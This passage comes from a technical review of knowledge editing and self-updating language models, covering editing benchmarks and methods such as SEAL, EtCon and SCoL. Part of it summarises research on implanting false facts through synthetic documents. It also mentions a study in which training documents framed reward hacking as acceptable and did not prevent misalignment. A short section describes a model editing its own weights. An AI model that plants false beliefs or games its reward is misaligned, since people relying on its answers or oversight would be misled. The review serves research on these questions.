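| Generalization | The same fact as a paraphrase, a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question or a reversed question | Answer in line with the new fact |
| Portability | Where was the chief scientist of OpenAI born? | Answer "Poland" instead of "Russia" |
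| Locality | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | Give the same answer as before the edit |
| Robustness | The user objects that the answer is wrong, up to ten times | Stand by the new fact |

Every model starts with an efficacy of 0%, so the score after editing is the share of errors repaired. FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer on the new answer, scored 100% on the older datasets but repaired only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. The table ranks the seven methods by efficacy, and the order was broadly the same for all three models.

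| Rank | Method | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GRACE (added memory) | Worse than the unedited model on every other form of the question; gives way easily to objections |
| 2 | ICE (new fact placed in the prompt) | The only clear improvement on other forms of the question; gives way easily to objections |
| 3 | LoRA (fine-tuning through added matrices) | Worse than the unedited model on some forms of the question |
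| 4 and 5 | ROME, MEMIT | Little gain on other forms; hold up well against objections on Llama 3 and Mistral |
| 6 | FT-M | Little gain on other forms; among the best at leaving other answers alone |
| 7 | FT-L (fine-tuning on the answer's last token) | Results vary greatly between models |

Oddly, GRACE's score fell on other forms of the question. Its memory must have changed some answers without making them right. If it had merely failed to match a rewording, the model would have given its old answer and the score would have stayed the same.

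The unedited models had failed every original question but got some of the other forms right. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions can be guessed, but some of the "confirmed" errors probably depended on the wording, and the right fact may already have been in the weights.

Portability was poor throughout. ICE improved slightly on the unedited model, and the other methods mostly did worse than no edit. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and ICE also changed more than 60% of the answers to locality questions. These questions are demanding because they concern the same subject as the edit, and an edit attached to "OpenAI" can easily change answers about the company's CEO as well. The robustness score is harder to interpret because it counts how often the model replies "Yes" when challenged, so a model that tends to say yes also scores well.

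### Tests that supply part of the answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked whether the usual way of scoring edits matches what a user would see. They assembled 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. (The answer key has errors of its own. It names the boxer Mary Kom, nominated in 2016, as the first woman nominated to India's upper house, but Rukmini Devi Arundale was nominated in 1952.)

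Many editing studies test models with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of the answer after being given the correct earlier words rather than its own. Suppose an edited model is asked, "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" The correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, but when generating freely the model would name Wilhelm Wien, who won ten years later. For simplicity, the table treats each word as one token.

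| Correct words supplied so far | Model's next word | Correct next word | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Wilhelm | Wilhelm | Yes |
| Wilhelm | Wien | Conrad | No |
| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | Yes |

The model scores 67% for an answer that names the wrong man. After the model makes a mistake, the test corrects it before the model continues, which a user could do only if they already knew the answer.

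The usual test also cuts the reply to the length of the correct answer. One edited model in the study answered this same question with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. When cut to three words, that reply matches the correct answer exactly. Other replies began correctly and then added something irrelevant or false.

Yang and colleagues tested how much each shortcut matters by removing them one after another, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

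| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
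| Reply runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The performance of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT fell most when the researchers let the reply run on. GRACE's performance fell most when they added instructions around the unchanged question. This sensitivity to the prompt probably explains why GRACE ranked first for efficacy in HalluEditBench but last here.

Across six methods and three models, average success on the new dataset fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. It also fell on two older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions in the new dataset can't be the main cause. The 38.9% average depends heavily on which methods are included, and would be about 56% without GRACE and WISE. The best single result was 69.1%, for ROME on Llama 3. A method that repairs about two errors in three is useful,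 but its success rate is far below the near-perfect scores earlier studies reported.

### Many edits in a row

Those figures come from making one edit and then starting again with a fresh model. In practice, corrections accumulate, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. FT-M still gave the new answer to 40.5% of the questions on average across the three models. The other methods averaged about 3%. (The study gives 9.3% for them, but that figure includes FT-M.)

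FT-M succeeded in repairing errors but also changed the answers to unrelated questions. On Llama 3, only 0.4% of those answers stayed the same. GRACE left all of them unchanged but repaired only about 2% of the errors.

To measure how the damage accumulated, the researchers gave MEMIT five batches of 20 facts. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as later batches were added, and MEMIT also had less success with each new batch than with the one before. It did best when it received all the facts at once, but no method tested in batches reached 30% success for 1,000 facts on Llama 3.

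In their later work on fine-tuning, Yang et al. traced much of this overwriting to the order of training. Editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. Yang et al. compared the two orders by using FT-M to teach 1,000 zsRE facts to Llama 3. When trained on one fact at a time, the model retained 51% of the first fifth of the facts and 96% of the last fifth. With repeated passes, it retained 97% to 99% of every fifth, and success on paraphrases rose from 67.2% to 91.8%.

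Training on corrections together requires keeping every past correction and retraining on the whole collection when a new one arrives, or saving up new corrections and adding them in groups. This takes few resources when the facts are short. Training on several facts at once also preserves the model's general abilities better than training on them one at a time, though the corrections carry over somewhat less well to paraphrases.

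### Facts that depend on the edited one

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) includes a news story in which Japan's parliament elects Kenji Sato as prime minister. A model updated with this fact should answer correctly when asked who leads Japan, which country Sato leads, and whether his predecessor still holds the post.

An edit made with ROME would probably miss both consequences, because it changes only what the model recalls from the word "Japan". Some questions also depend on a fact without naming its subject. Another example from the same work is the question of who heads the government in the singer Mon Laferte's home country, which requires the model to first recall that she comes from Chile.

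The names of heads of government are also among the riskiest facts to edit. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict the side effects of edits from overlap in a model's internal representations. It lists the name of Spain's head of government as affecting 296 other facts, few of which should change.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to generate tests of an edit's consequences automatically. Their software collects facts from DBpedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia, and looks for rules that usually hold among them. A language model then uses the rules to write questions. If an edit changes who a model names as US president, for example, its answers about the president's spouse and vice president should change too.

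With two of the three methods, models scored lower on the consequences of edits than on the edits themselves. On one dataset, the score for word overlap with the correct answer (out of 100) fell from 16.4 to 8.7 for ROME on the medium-sized GPT-2, and from 24.6 to 0.5 for fine-tuning on the large one. But all the models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and none gave exactly the right answer to more than 8% of the questions about the edited facts. An edit that failed can't be expected to change answers about its consequences.

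The third method, which alters individual neurons, scored 1.3 on the edits and 14.3 on their supposed consequences. The model could evidently answer some of the questions about consequences without the edit. One of them, for instance, asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. Some of the rules used to derive the consequences are also only tendencies. The researchers expect a change in the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to change her husband's, but a person's nationality doesn't always change when their spouse's does.

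Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from a newer model in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They made 839 edits to Llama 3 8B using RippleEdits, whose questions test such consequences. With AlphaEdit, 99.2% of the edits themselves succeeded. Scores were 43% to 63% on three measures of whether related facts changed as they should, and 41% and 56% on two measures of whether other facts stayed the same.

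These scores are low considering that the researchers gave every method a set of related facts to edit along with the main one, so the model didn't have to infer all the consequences itself. Their own method chooses the new values for all these facts together and rejects an edit when the values don't fit. It raised the three scores for consequences to 58–73% and the two for preservation to 64% and 72%, but it rejected 3.7% of the edits.

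### EtCon: editing, then consolidating

With teacher forcing, editing methods train a model to predict the new answer after correct earlier words, but in use the model has to continue from its own words. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a second stage in which the model is trained by generating whole answers.

The first stage is a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model writes out reasoning for each question, and the software replaces its final answer with the new fact. Training then changes only the MLPs in five layers. For each word, it compares the current probability with the probability before the edit:

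ratio = probability now / probability before the edit

Training stops raising a word's probability once it passes 1.6 times its starting value, such as 16% for a word that began at 10%. This limit prevents a single edit from distorting the model.

In the second stage, the model writes eight answers to each question. Each answer earns 0.7 for the right fact, 0.15 for containing nothing superfluous, 0.1 for agreeing with its own reasoning and 0.05 for the right format. Training makes an answer more likely if it beats the average of its group:

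advantage = reward − average reward of the eight answers

If three of eight answers score 1 and the other five score 0.3 because they have the wrong fact, the average is 0.56. The right answers get an advantage of +0.44 and the wrong ones −0.26. If all eight are wrong and otherwise equally good, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the first stage must make the right answer appear at least occasionally.

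The results fit this account. On zsRE, the second stage alone raised the success rate of an unedited Llama 3 from 2.8% to 5.2%. After fine-tuning with FT-M, the second stage raised it from 16.6% to 62.9%. The table shows results for Llama 3 after 1,000 successive edits on the dataset from the Mirage study, with the model writing its answers freely.

| Method | Edited questions right | Paraphrases right | Unrelated questions right |
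| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 12.7% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| FT-M | 34.1% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.2% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| WISE | 8.1% | 13.3% | 0.9% |
| GRACE | 15.4% | 13.4% | 34.2% |
| EtCon | 70.7% | 62.7% | 33.6% |

EtCon succeeded more than twice as often as the next best method, and most of its corrections held when the question was paraphrased. But it also caused the model to lose about a quarter of its correct answers to unrelated questions. After 3,000 edits on zsRE, EtCon's success rate had fallen from 73.5% to 58.2%, while FT-M's was near zero.

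Part of this lead may come from repetition. The second stage goes back over all the edits together, which the other methods in the table never do, and Yang et al. found that repeated passes alone greatly improve fine-tuning. The EtCon paper includes no comparison with fine-tuning that uses repeated passes, or with retrieval.

The extra parts of the reward mattered. Without the reward for consistency, success on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 51.6%, because models learned to state the required answer and then take it back. One edit was meant to make the Portuguese football coach Fernando Santos a US citizen. The model reasoned that he was Portuguese, answered "United States of America" and then added a correction. The training is meant to suppress such reversals when an edit is true. Here the edit was false and the model's correction was right, but the training would suppress it too, so EtCon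 depends on someone checking the facts first.

EtCon still handles the consequences of an edit poorly. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer to 54.1% of direct questions but correctly answered only 24.2% of questions that also required a second fact. The unedited model correctly answered 69.1% of the equivalent questions about its original facts, so it could combine facts it had learned in the ordinary way. EtCon's second stage also takes a lot of computation. Fifteen training steps took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, which suggests six or seven hours for the full 100 steps, while FT-M needs about 0.6 seconds per edit.

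### Corrections kept outside the original weights

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, introduced in 2022, keeps a list of corrections. A classifier decides whether a question concerns one of them, and if so, a smaller model answers using the stored correction. GRACE stores hidden states from edited questions. When a new question produces a similar hidden state, GRACE replaces a layer's output with a stored value. WISE trains a copy of some of the weights and sends each question either to the copy or to the originals.

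In principle, deleting the memory in these designs undoes the edits, and questions that don't trigger it get the old answer. This depends on how well the trigger selects the relevant questions. GRACE's trigger is so narrow that added instructions can defeat it. WISE's also seems too broad. In tests by Yang and colleagues, WISE preserved only 0.3% to 18.4% of unrelated answers after 1,000 edits, presumably because many unrelated questions went to the edited copy. Neither that study nor HalluEditBench tested SERAC, and the negation test by Liu and colleagues covered only methods that alter the original weights. Liu and colleagues object that added modules keep growing because they take in new facts without discarding old ones.

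Retrieval also keeps corrections outside the weights, but stores them as text. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with editing and fine-tuning on 506,035 questions about facts added or changed in Wikidata between February and July 2024. Before any updates, the five models tested, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, couldn't answer 82% of the questions on average.

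ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's within 10,000 updates. Plain fine-tuning with LoRA worked well for about 100,000 updates and then got worse. Blending the newly trained matrices with the previous ones after each batch of updates kept accuracy stable to the end, but the model learned less at first.

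Retrieval was the most accurate by a wide margin. It answered the updated questions almost perfectly because its collection contained the same questions with their answers. Paraphrases are a fairer test, and it got 78.6% of those right. By the end, answering took up to twice as long as without retrieval. Accuracy on paraphrases of earlier updates also fell as the collection grew, even though no weights had changed, because there were more irrelevant entries that the search could return.

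Retrieval barely helped with questions that combined two updated facts. For example, answering "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" requires knowing that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't include the word "iPod", so the search has little information to use. Retrieval found both facts for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

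## Models that update their own weights

In most of the experiments so far, people or outside software prepared each correction. A self-updating model does some of this work itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, called SEAL. A model reads a passage, writes notes about it and trains on the notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

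### Learning to write useful notes

The passages came from SQuAD, a dataset of short texts with questions and reference answers. In the main experiment, the researchers prompted Qwen 2.5 7B to list the implications of each passage, which could include restatements as well as inferences. For a passage about Jakub Pachocki replacing Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, the list might include the facts that Pachocki works for OpenAI and that Sutskever no longer holds the post. Such lists give the model a fact in several wordings, which greatly improved recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies.

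SEAL also trains the model to write better notes. An inner loop tests each set of notes, and an outer loop trains the model on the best ones.

1. The software takes 50 passages, and the model writes five sets of notes for each.
2. For each set of notes, the inner loop does the following:
   - It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, using LoRA.
   - It asks the copy the questions about the passage, without the passage in the prompt.
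   - It records the share of right answers, averaged over three training runs, and discards the copy.
3. For each passage, the software keeps the set of notes that led to the highest accuracy.
4. It fine-tunes the model to write notes like these when given the passage.
5. The improved model starts again at step 1. The researchers ran two rounds.

Step 4 is a simple form of reinforcement learning. A gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise or lower some quantity. To raise the expected reward, training should follow:

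average of r × ∇ log p(notes | passage)

Here ∇ log p is the gradient that makes a set of notes more probable, and r is 1 for the best set and 0 for the others. Sets with a reward of zero contribute nothing, so ordinary fine-tuning on the best notes moves the weights in this direction. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning methods that are more widely used, but found them unstable.

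### How much the notes helped

The researchers tested the methods on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They either updated a fresh copy of the model for each passage or trained one model on all 200 passages together.

| Training text | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (unedited model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
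| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, so most of the gain came from the notes. With one passage at a time, SEAL's notes led to about seven more correct answers than GPT-4.1's, too few to show that SEAL's were better. Still, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write notes about as useful as those of a much stronger model.

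The instruction mattered as much as the training. Zweiger and colleagues tried five instructions, again with one passage at a time.

| Instruction to the model | Before SEAL training | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
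| Rewrite the passage as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

An untrained model that simply rewrote the passage did better than the trained model that listed implications. SEAL training helped with every instruction, but the gains varied from 2.5 to 11.4 points. (The researchers describe them as roughly 6 to 11 points, which leaves out the long list.)

Most of the notes were statements, so a right answer shows that the model could use the information to answer a question. But each question had only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether the updated models answered consistently when a question was reworded. It also measured learning in general rather than correction. The unedited model already answered a third of the questions correctly, and the results don't show how many of its wrong answers became right or how many right ones became wrong.

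### Letting the model choose the instruction

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the instruction as well. In each round of training, Qwen3-8B generated five instructions, along with training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. One version gave the model no examples, while the other gave it the two best and two worst instructions so far, starting with four from SEAL.

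| Source of the instruction | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy | Accuracy after four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: list implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| People: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| The model, without examples | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| The model, with examples | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The 4.4% came from a learning rate so high that it damaged the model. Two rounds later, the same version reached 45.1% by paraphrasing the passage in several formats and then listing implications, a method that resembled a mix of its two best starting examples. Without examples, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which probably preserved few of the facts the questions tested.

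Both versions soon stopped producing varied instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the five instructions in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 with examples and from 0.79 to about 0.92 without them. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the training step, because an instruction that does slightly better than the rest fills most of the next training set.

An untrained model following a human-written instruction had the highest accuracy in the experiment, and training made that model worse. Its rewrites became shorter over the rounds of training, so it may have learned to leave out details it might get wrong. However, Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training text and used settings that Zweiger and colleagues had tuned for an older model, so the decline may not occur in SEAL's original form.

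### Forgetting after successive updates

A model that keeps up with the news would have to update its weights repeatedly. Zweiger and colleagues tried eight updates in a row, and accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so it doesn't penalize forgetting earlier ones.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, added a penalty for forgetting. In their method, SCoL, the model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and the software trains LoRA matrices only in those layers. The reward for a choice of layers is:

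reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

The researchers set λ to 1. If one choice gives 40% accuracy on the new passage but lowers accuracy on earlier ones by 10 points, its reward is 0.30. A choice that gives 35% accuracy on the new passage and lowers accuracy on earlier ones by only 2 points has a higher reward, 0.33.

They then updated a model on 100 SQuAD passages in a row. Every method that updated the model trained it on the same notes, which a SEAL-trained model had written.

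| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, but the updated model still did worse on these passages than a model that had never been updated on them. Choosing which layers to update also contributed little to retention. A model that always updated its last ten layers retained 20.1%, although its accuracy just after each update was lower, at 28.8%.

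SEAL's collapse may be partly due to the training settings. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all 100 passages together, and it reached only 26.5%, below the unedited model. Zweiger and colleagues had gained 11 points by training on 200 passages together, using a different version of Qwen and five sets of notes per passage instead of one. Yang and colleagues also got good results when they fine-tuned models on a whole set of corrections in repeated passes.

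Training a model to update itself also needs a lot of computation. SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to test one set of notes, and a round requires 750 tests (50 passages, five sets of notes per passage and three runs per set), or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Once the model can write good notes, a new passage needs only one set and one short training run. SCoL tries ten choices of layers for each passage during training, and it can't process passages in parallel because each update changes the model that makes the next choice.

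### Facts learned from thousands of documents

SEAL uses a small set of notes for each passage, while synthetic document fine-tuning uses tens of thousands of documents, written by a language model, that all treat a particular fact as true. Researchers choose the fact, so the model being updated has less control than in SEAL.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted recent news, contained subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or conflicted with basic science (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

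For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The training set combined 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helped stop the trained model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers. The researchers compared this method with the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, to which they gave the same description as a series of single-sentence edits.

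One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the fact directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.

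| Method | Applies the fact in related tasks | Keeps the fact when challenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often gives it up |
| AlphaEdit | Seldom | Seldom |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, except for blatant errors | Usually, except for blatant errors |

These aren't tests of strict paraphrases, but many are harder, because the model has to bring up a fact that the question doesn't mention. The variety of the documents was important, since training on paraphrases of the original description worked less well, even though paraphrases also provide many wordings.

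Longer reasoning didn't reliably help a model reject implanted false facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice, but still answered with the implanted figure of 450°F.

Blatant errors were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false, so the change in framing was enough to bring back the original knowledge. Similarly, in a smaller Llama model, probes trained on the hidden states could separate most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that a difference in hidden states doesn't prove disbelief, since the synthetic documents also differ from ordinary text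 in style.

The results probably overstate how clearly the models took a side, because the researchers left out answers that favoured neither the true nor the false version. Even so, they show that a correction made this way can hold well beyond its original wording, and that a false claim can too. A developer who trains on a mistaken document could therefore create an error that survives rewording and argument.

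This training can also affect what models know about other things. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. They measured how much more often a model answered "real" for real things than for fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart.

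Sutradhar and Roger then trained one model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They placed before each training document the false fact that it assumed, using up to 10,000 such facts. On simple questions about facts not covered in training, the model used the supplied fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9%. It kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it gave up the supplied fact more readily under pressure than a model trained on that fact alone. The method therefore only partly overcame the weakness of prompting that Slocum and colleagues had found.

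A model may also accept a claim without changing its behaviour much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The hope was that a model with this belief would not become misaligned in other ways after learning to reward hack, but the documents didn't prevent that misalignment.

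### Changing weights without training

All these methods use gradients to turn text into weight changes. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked gradients and had a model write the changes itself. Qwen3.5 27B received its graded answers to 256 practice math problems. It could run code on its weights, read its hidden states, and compare its edited and unedited versions. When it chose an edit to keep, the software tested the edit on 256 reserved problems and reported the result. The model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

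In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times. In three of those sessions, it had no edit that its own tests supported. In the other two, the gain on the reserved problems was only 0.2 points. The researchers evaluated the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The unedited model got 57.2% right, and the edits from sessions 1, 2 and 8 raised this to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant.

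Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. However, every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. If the sessions had run in the opposite order, accuracy would have risen to 63.8% and then fallen to 61.3% and 57.8%. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a useful edit, but not that it can keep improving itself.

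The edits were simple. In session 8, the model added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers that keep a running summary of earlier text. By its own account, this made old content fade faster, so that long reasoning was less likely to get stuck. In session 2, it compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and found the direction u in which they differed. It then changed two matrices in layer 63:

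W′ = W − 5uuᵀW

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along u by −4 and leaves the rest alone.

Both edits addressed the model's failure to finish answers within the limit of 16,384 tokens. An answer counted as wrong if the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered. Dividing the share of right answers by the share that finished gives the accuracy among finished answers, which helps separate gains from finishing more often from gains in accuracy.

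| Model | Right answers | Answers that ran out of tokens | Right answers as a share of finished ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| After session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| After session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The edited models finished more answers, but the finished answers were no more likely to be right. The share of all answers that were finished but wrong rose slightly after session 8, from 9.2% to 10.1%. The model's edits fixed its tendency not to stop, but there is no sign that they corrected false beliefs. A higher token limit might have recovered some of the same answers.

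The researchers also gave smaller models a session on their own weights. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and 90% of its code runs failed. The 4-billion-weight model changed 240 sets of weights and got every problem wrong in its tests, but withdrew the changes at the end. The 9-billion-weight model concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but still submitted an edit, which lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but they report only one such full session for each smaller model, and the largest model submitted nothing in most of its sessions.

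In a separate test, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27B model, which then got every problem wrong. They told the original model only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix by looking for unusually large weights and capped them, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. It also capped weights in 19 undamaged matrices. Without those changes, accuracy would have reached 55.0%. False facts would be harder to find this way because they don't stand out in the weights as corrupt values of this size do.

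### Where the signal of error comes from

A model can correct itself only if something indicates that an answer is wrong. In these experiments, the indication came from different places.

| Method | What guides the update | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEAL | Questions about the passage, with reference answers | The passage and the reference answers |
| SCoL, in a version without questions | How much more probable the passage becomes | The passage |
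| Synthetic documents | The fact that the researchers chose | That fact |
| Editing by Fan and colleagues | Graded practice answers and the token limit | The answer key |
| Self-judged rewards | The model's own verdict, confidence or majority answer | The model's existing judgement |

A passage can supply a fact that the model lacks, but a method that treats the passage as true will also teach the model any mistakes in it. For example, the version of SCoL without questions rewards a model for making the new text more probable and penalizes it for making earlier texts less probable, so a false text can earn the same reward as a true one. In a test on 40 long documents, this version got 42.3% of answers right without seeing the text, compared with 38.0% for the unedited model with the full text in its prompt. The approach can therefore work without labelled questions, though the difference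 is equivalent to fewer than two of the 40 documents.

SEAL needs reference answers, which most documents don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. These questions could reveal information that the notes failed to teach. But if the model misunderstood the passage, its notes and questions could contain the same error, and the update would seem to have succeeded.

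Grading answers can show that a model is wrong even when it is confident. Running out of tokens is an unusually easy failure to detect because anyone can see that the answer is missing without knowing the right one, whereas a fluent false answer has no such visible sign.

Some methods have the model provide its own reward, for example by treating its majority answer as correct. This has improved results in mathematics, and it can work when the right answer is already the most common one. It fails when a model confidently repeats an error. Suppose a model is asked eight times who developed Yahoo! Messenger, and it answers "Microsoft" seven times and "Yahoo", the correct answer, once. Training would then make "Microsoft" more likely because, as in EtCon, it reinforces answers whose reward is above the group's average.

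| Source of the reward | Reward for "Microsoft" | Reward for "Yahoo" | Average reward | Advantage of "Microsoft" | Advantage of "Yahoo" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| Majority answer | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

Training with the answer key favours the right answer, but training with the majority answer makes it even rarer and may leave the model with a self-consistent error. Rewarding confidence would have a similar effect if the model is more confident in "Microsoft". Asking the model to check its answers helps only if its judgement is better than its first response, and Tan and colleagues found these checks less reliable on self-consistent errors.

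If all eight answers are "Microsoft", the model learns nothing from either reward. The majority reward gives all eight full marks, so nothing appears to need fixing. The answer-key reward gives them all zero, so a developer at least knows to add a document with the right answer to the training text.

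## Editing medical knowledge in the weights

A model that confidently repeats an error needs the right answer from an outside source, which in medicine can be a textbook or guideline. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether editing methods can write this knowledge into a model's weights. Its benchmark, MedEditBench, checks whether the edited model can use a new fact to answer a question that describes a patient.

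### From a textbook fact to a patient

The researchers took multiple-choice questions, each with a written explanation, from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams, and MedExQA, which covers fields such as clinical psychology and biomedical engineering. They built a separate set of tests for each model.

1. The model answers each question with the explanation in the prompt. If it still gets the question wrong, the researchers discard it, because the explanation may not support the answer.
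2. The model answers the remaining questions without the explanation. The ones it gets wrong become the edits.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, uses the explanations to write new questions about patients. Some apply the same fact, and others move away from it.
4. The model answers the new questions before any editing. The researchers keep a question that applies the fact only if the model fails it, and one that moves away from the fact only if the model gets it right.

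Efficacy is accuracy on the edited questions, generalization is accuracy on patient scenarios that apply the edited fact, and retention is accuracy on questions that the edit shouldn't affect. An unedited model should therefore score 0% on efficacy and generalization and 100% on retention. Answering the scenarios requires more than recognizing a paraphrase, so generalization here is closer to what other benchmarks call portability.

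One of the edited facts is that pathologists use the Masson trichrome stain to diagnose granular corneal dystrophy, an inherited eye disease. According to the explanation, the disease begins in the first ten years of life with recurrent erosions. It leaves small white deposits in the cornea that look like crumbs or snowflakes, and the stain turns them bright red. A scenario based on this fact could describe an eight-year-old with repeated erosions and crumb-like deposits, then ask which stain would confirm the diagnosis. The edited model would have to identify the disease from its signs before it could use the new fact.

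### Low scores for bare answers

Chen and colleagues tested LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and AnyEdit. AnyEdit splits a long text into pieces and edits them into the model one after another. The researchers first followed the usual practice of editing only the correct answer, such as "Masson trichrome", into the model.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, every method corrected fewer than half of the edited questions. The study lists two exceptions, at 53.9% and 53%, but those figures are averages of efficacy, generalization and retention. Generalization ranged from 7% to 50%, and retention from 50% to 93%.

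An unedited model would average 33.3% by keeping all its old answers, so the averages overstate how well editing works. On MedMCQA, MEMIT averaged 31.9% for the smaller model, which is worse than not editing it.

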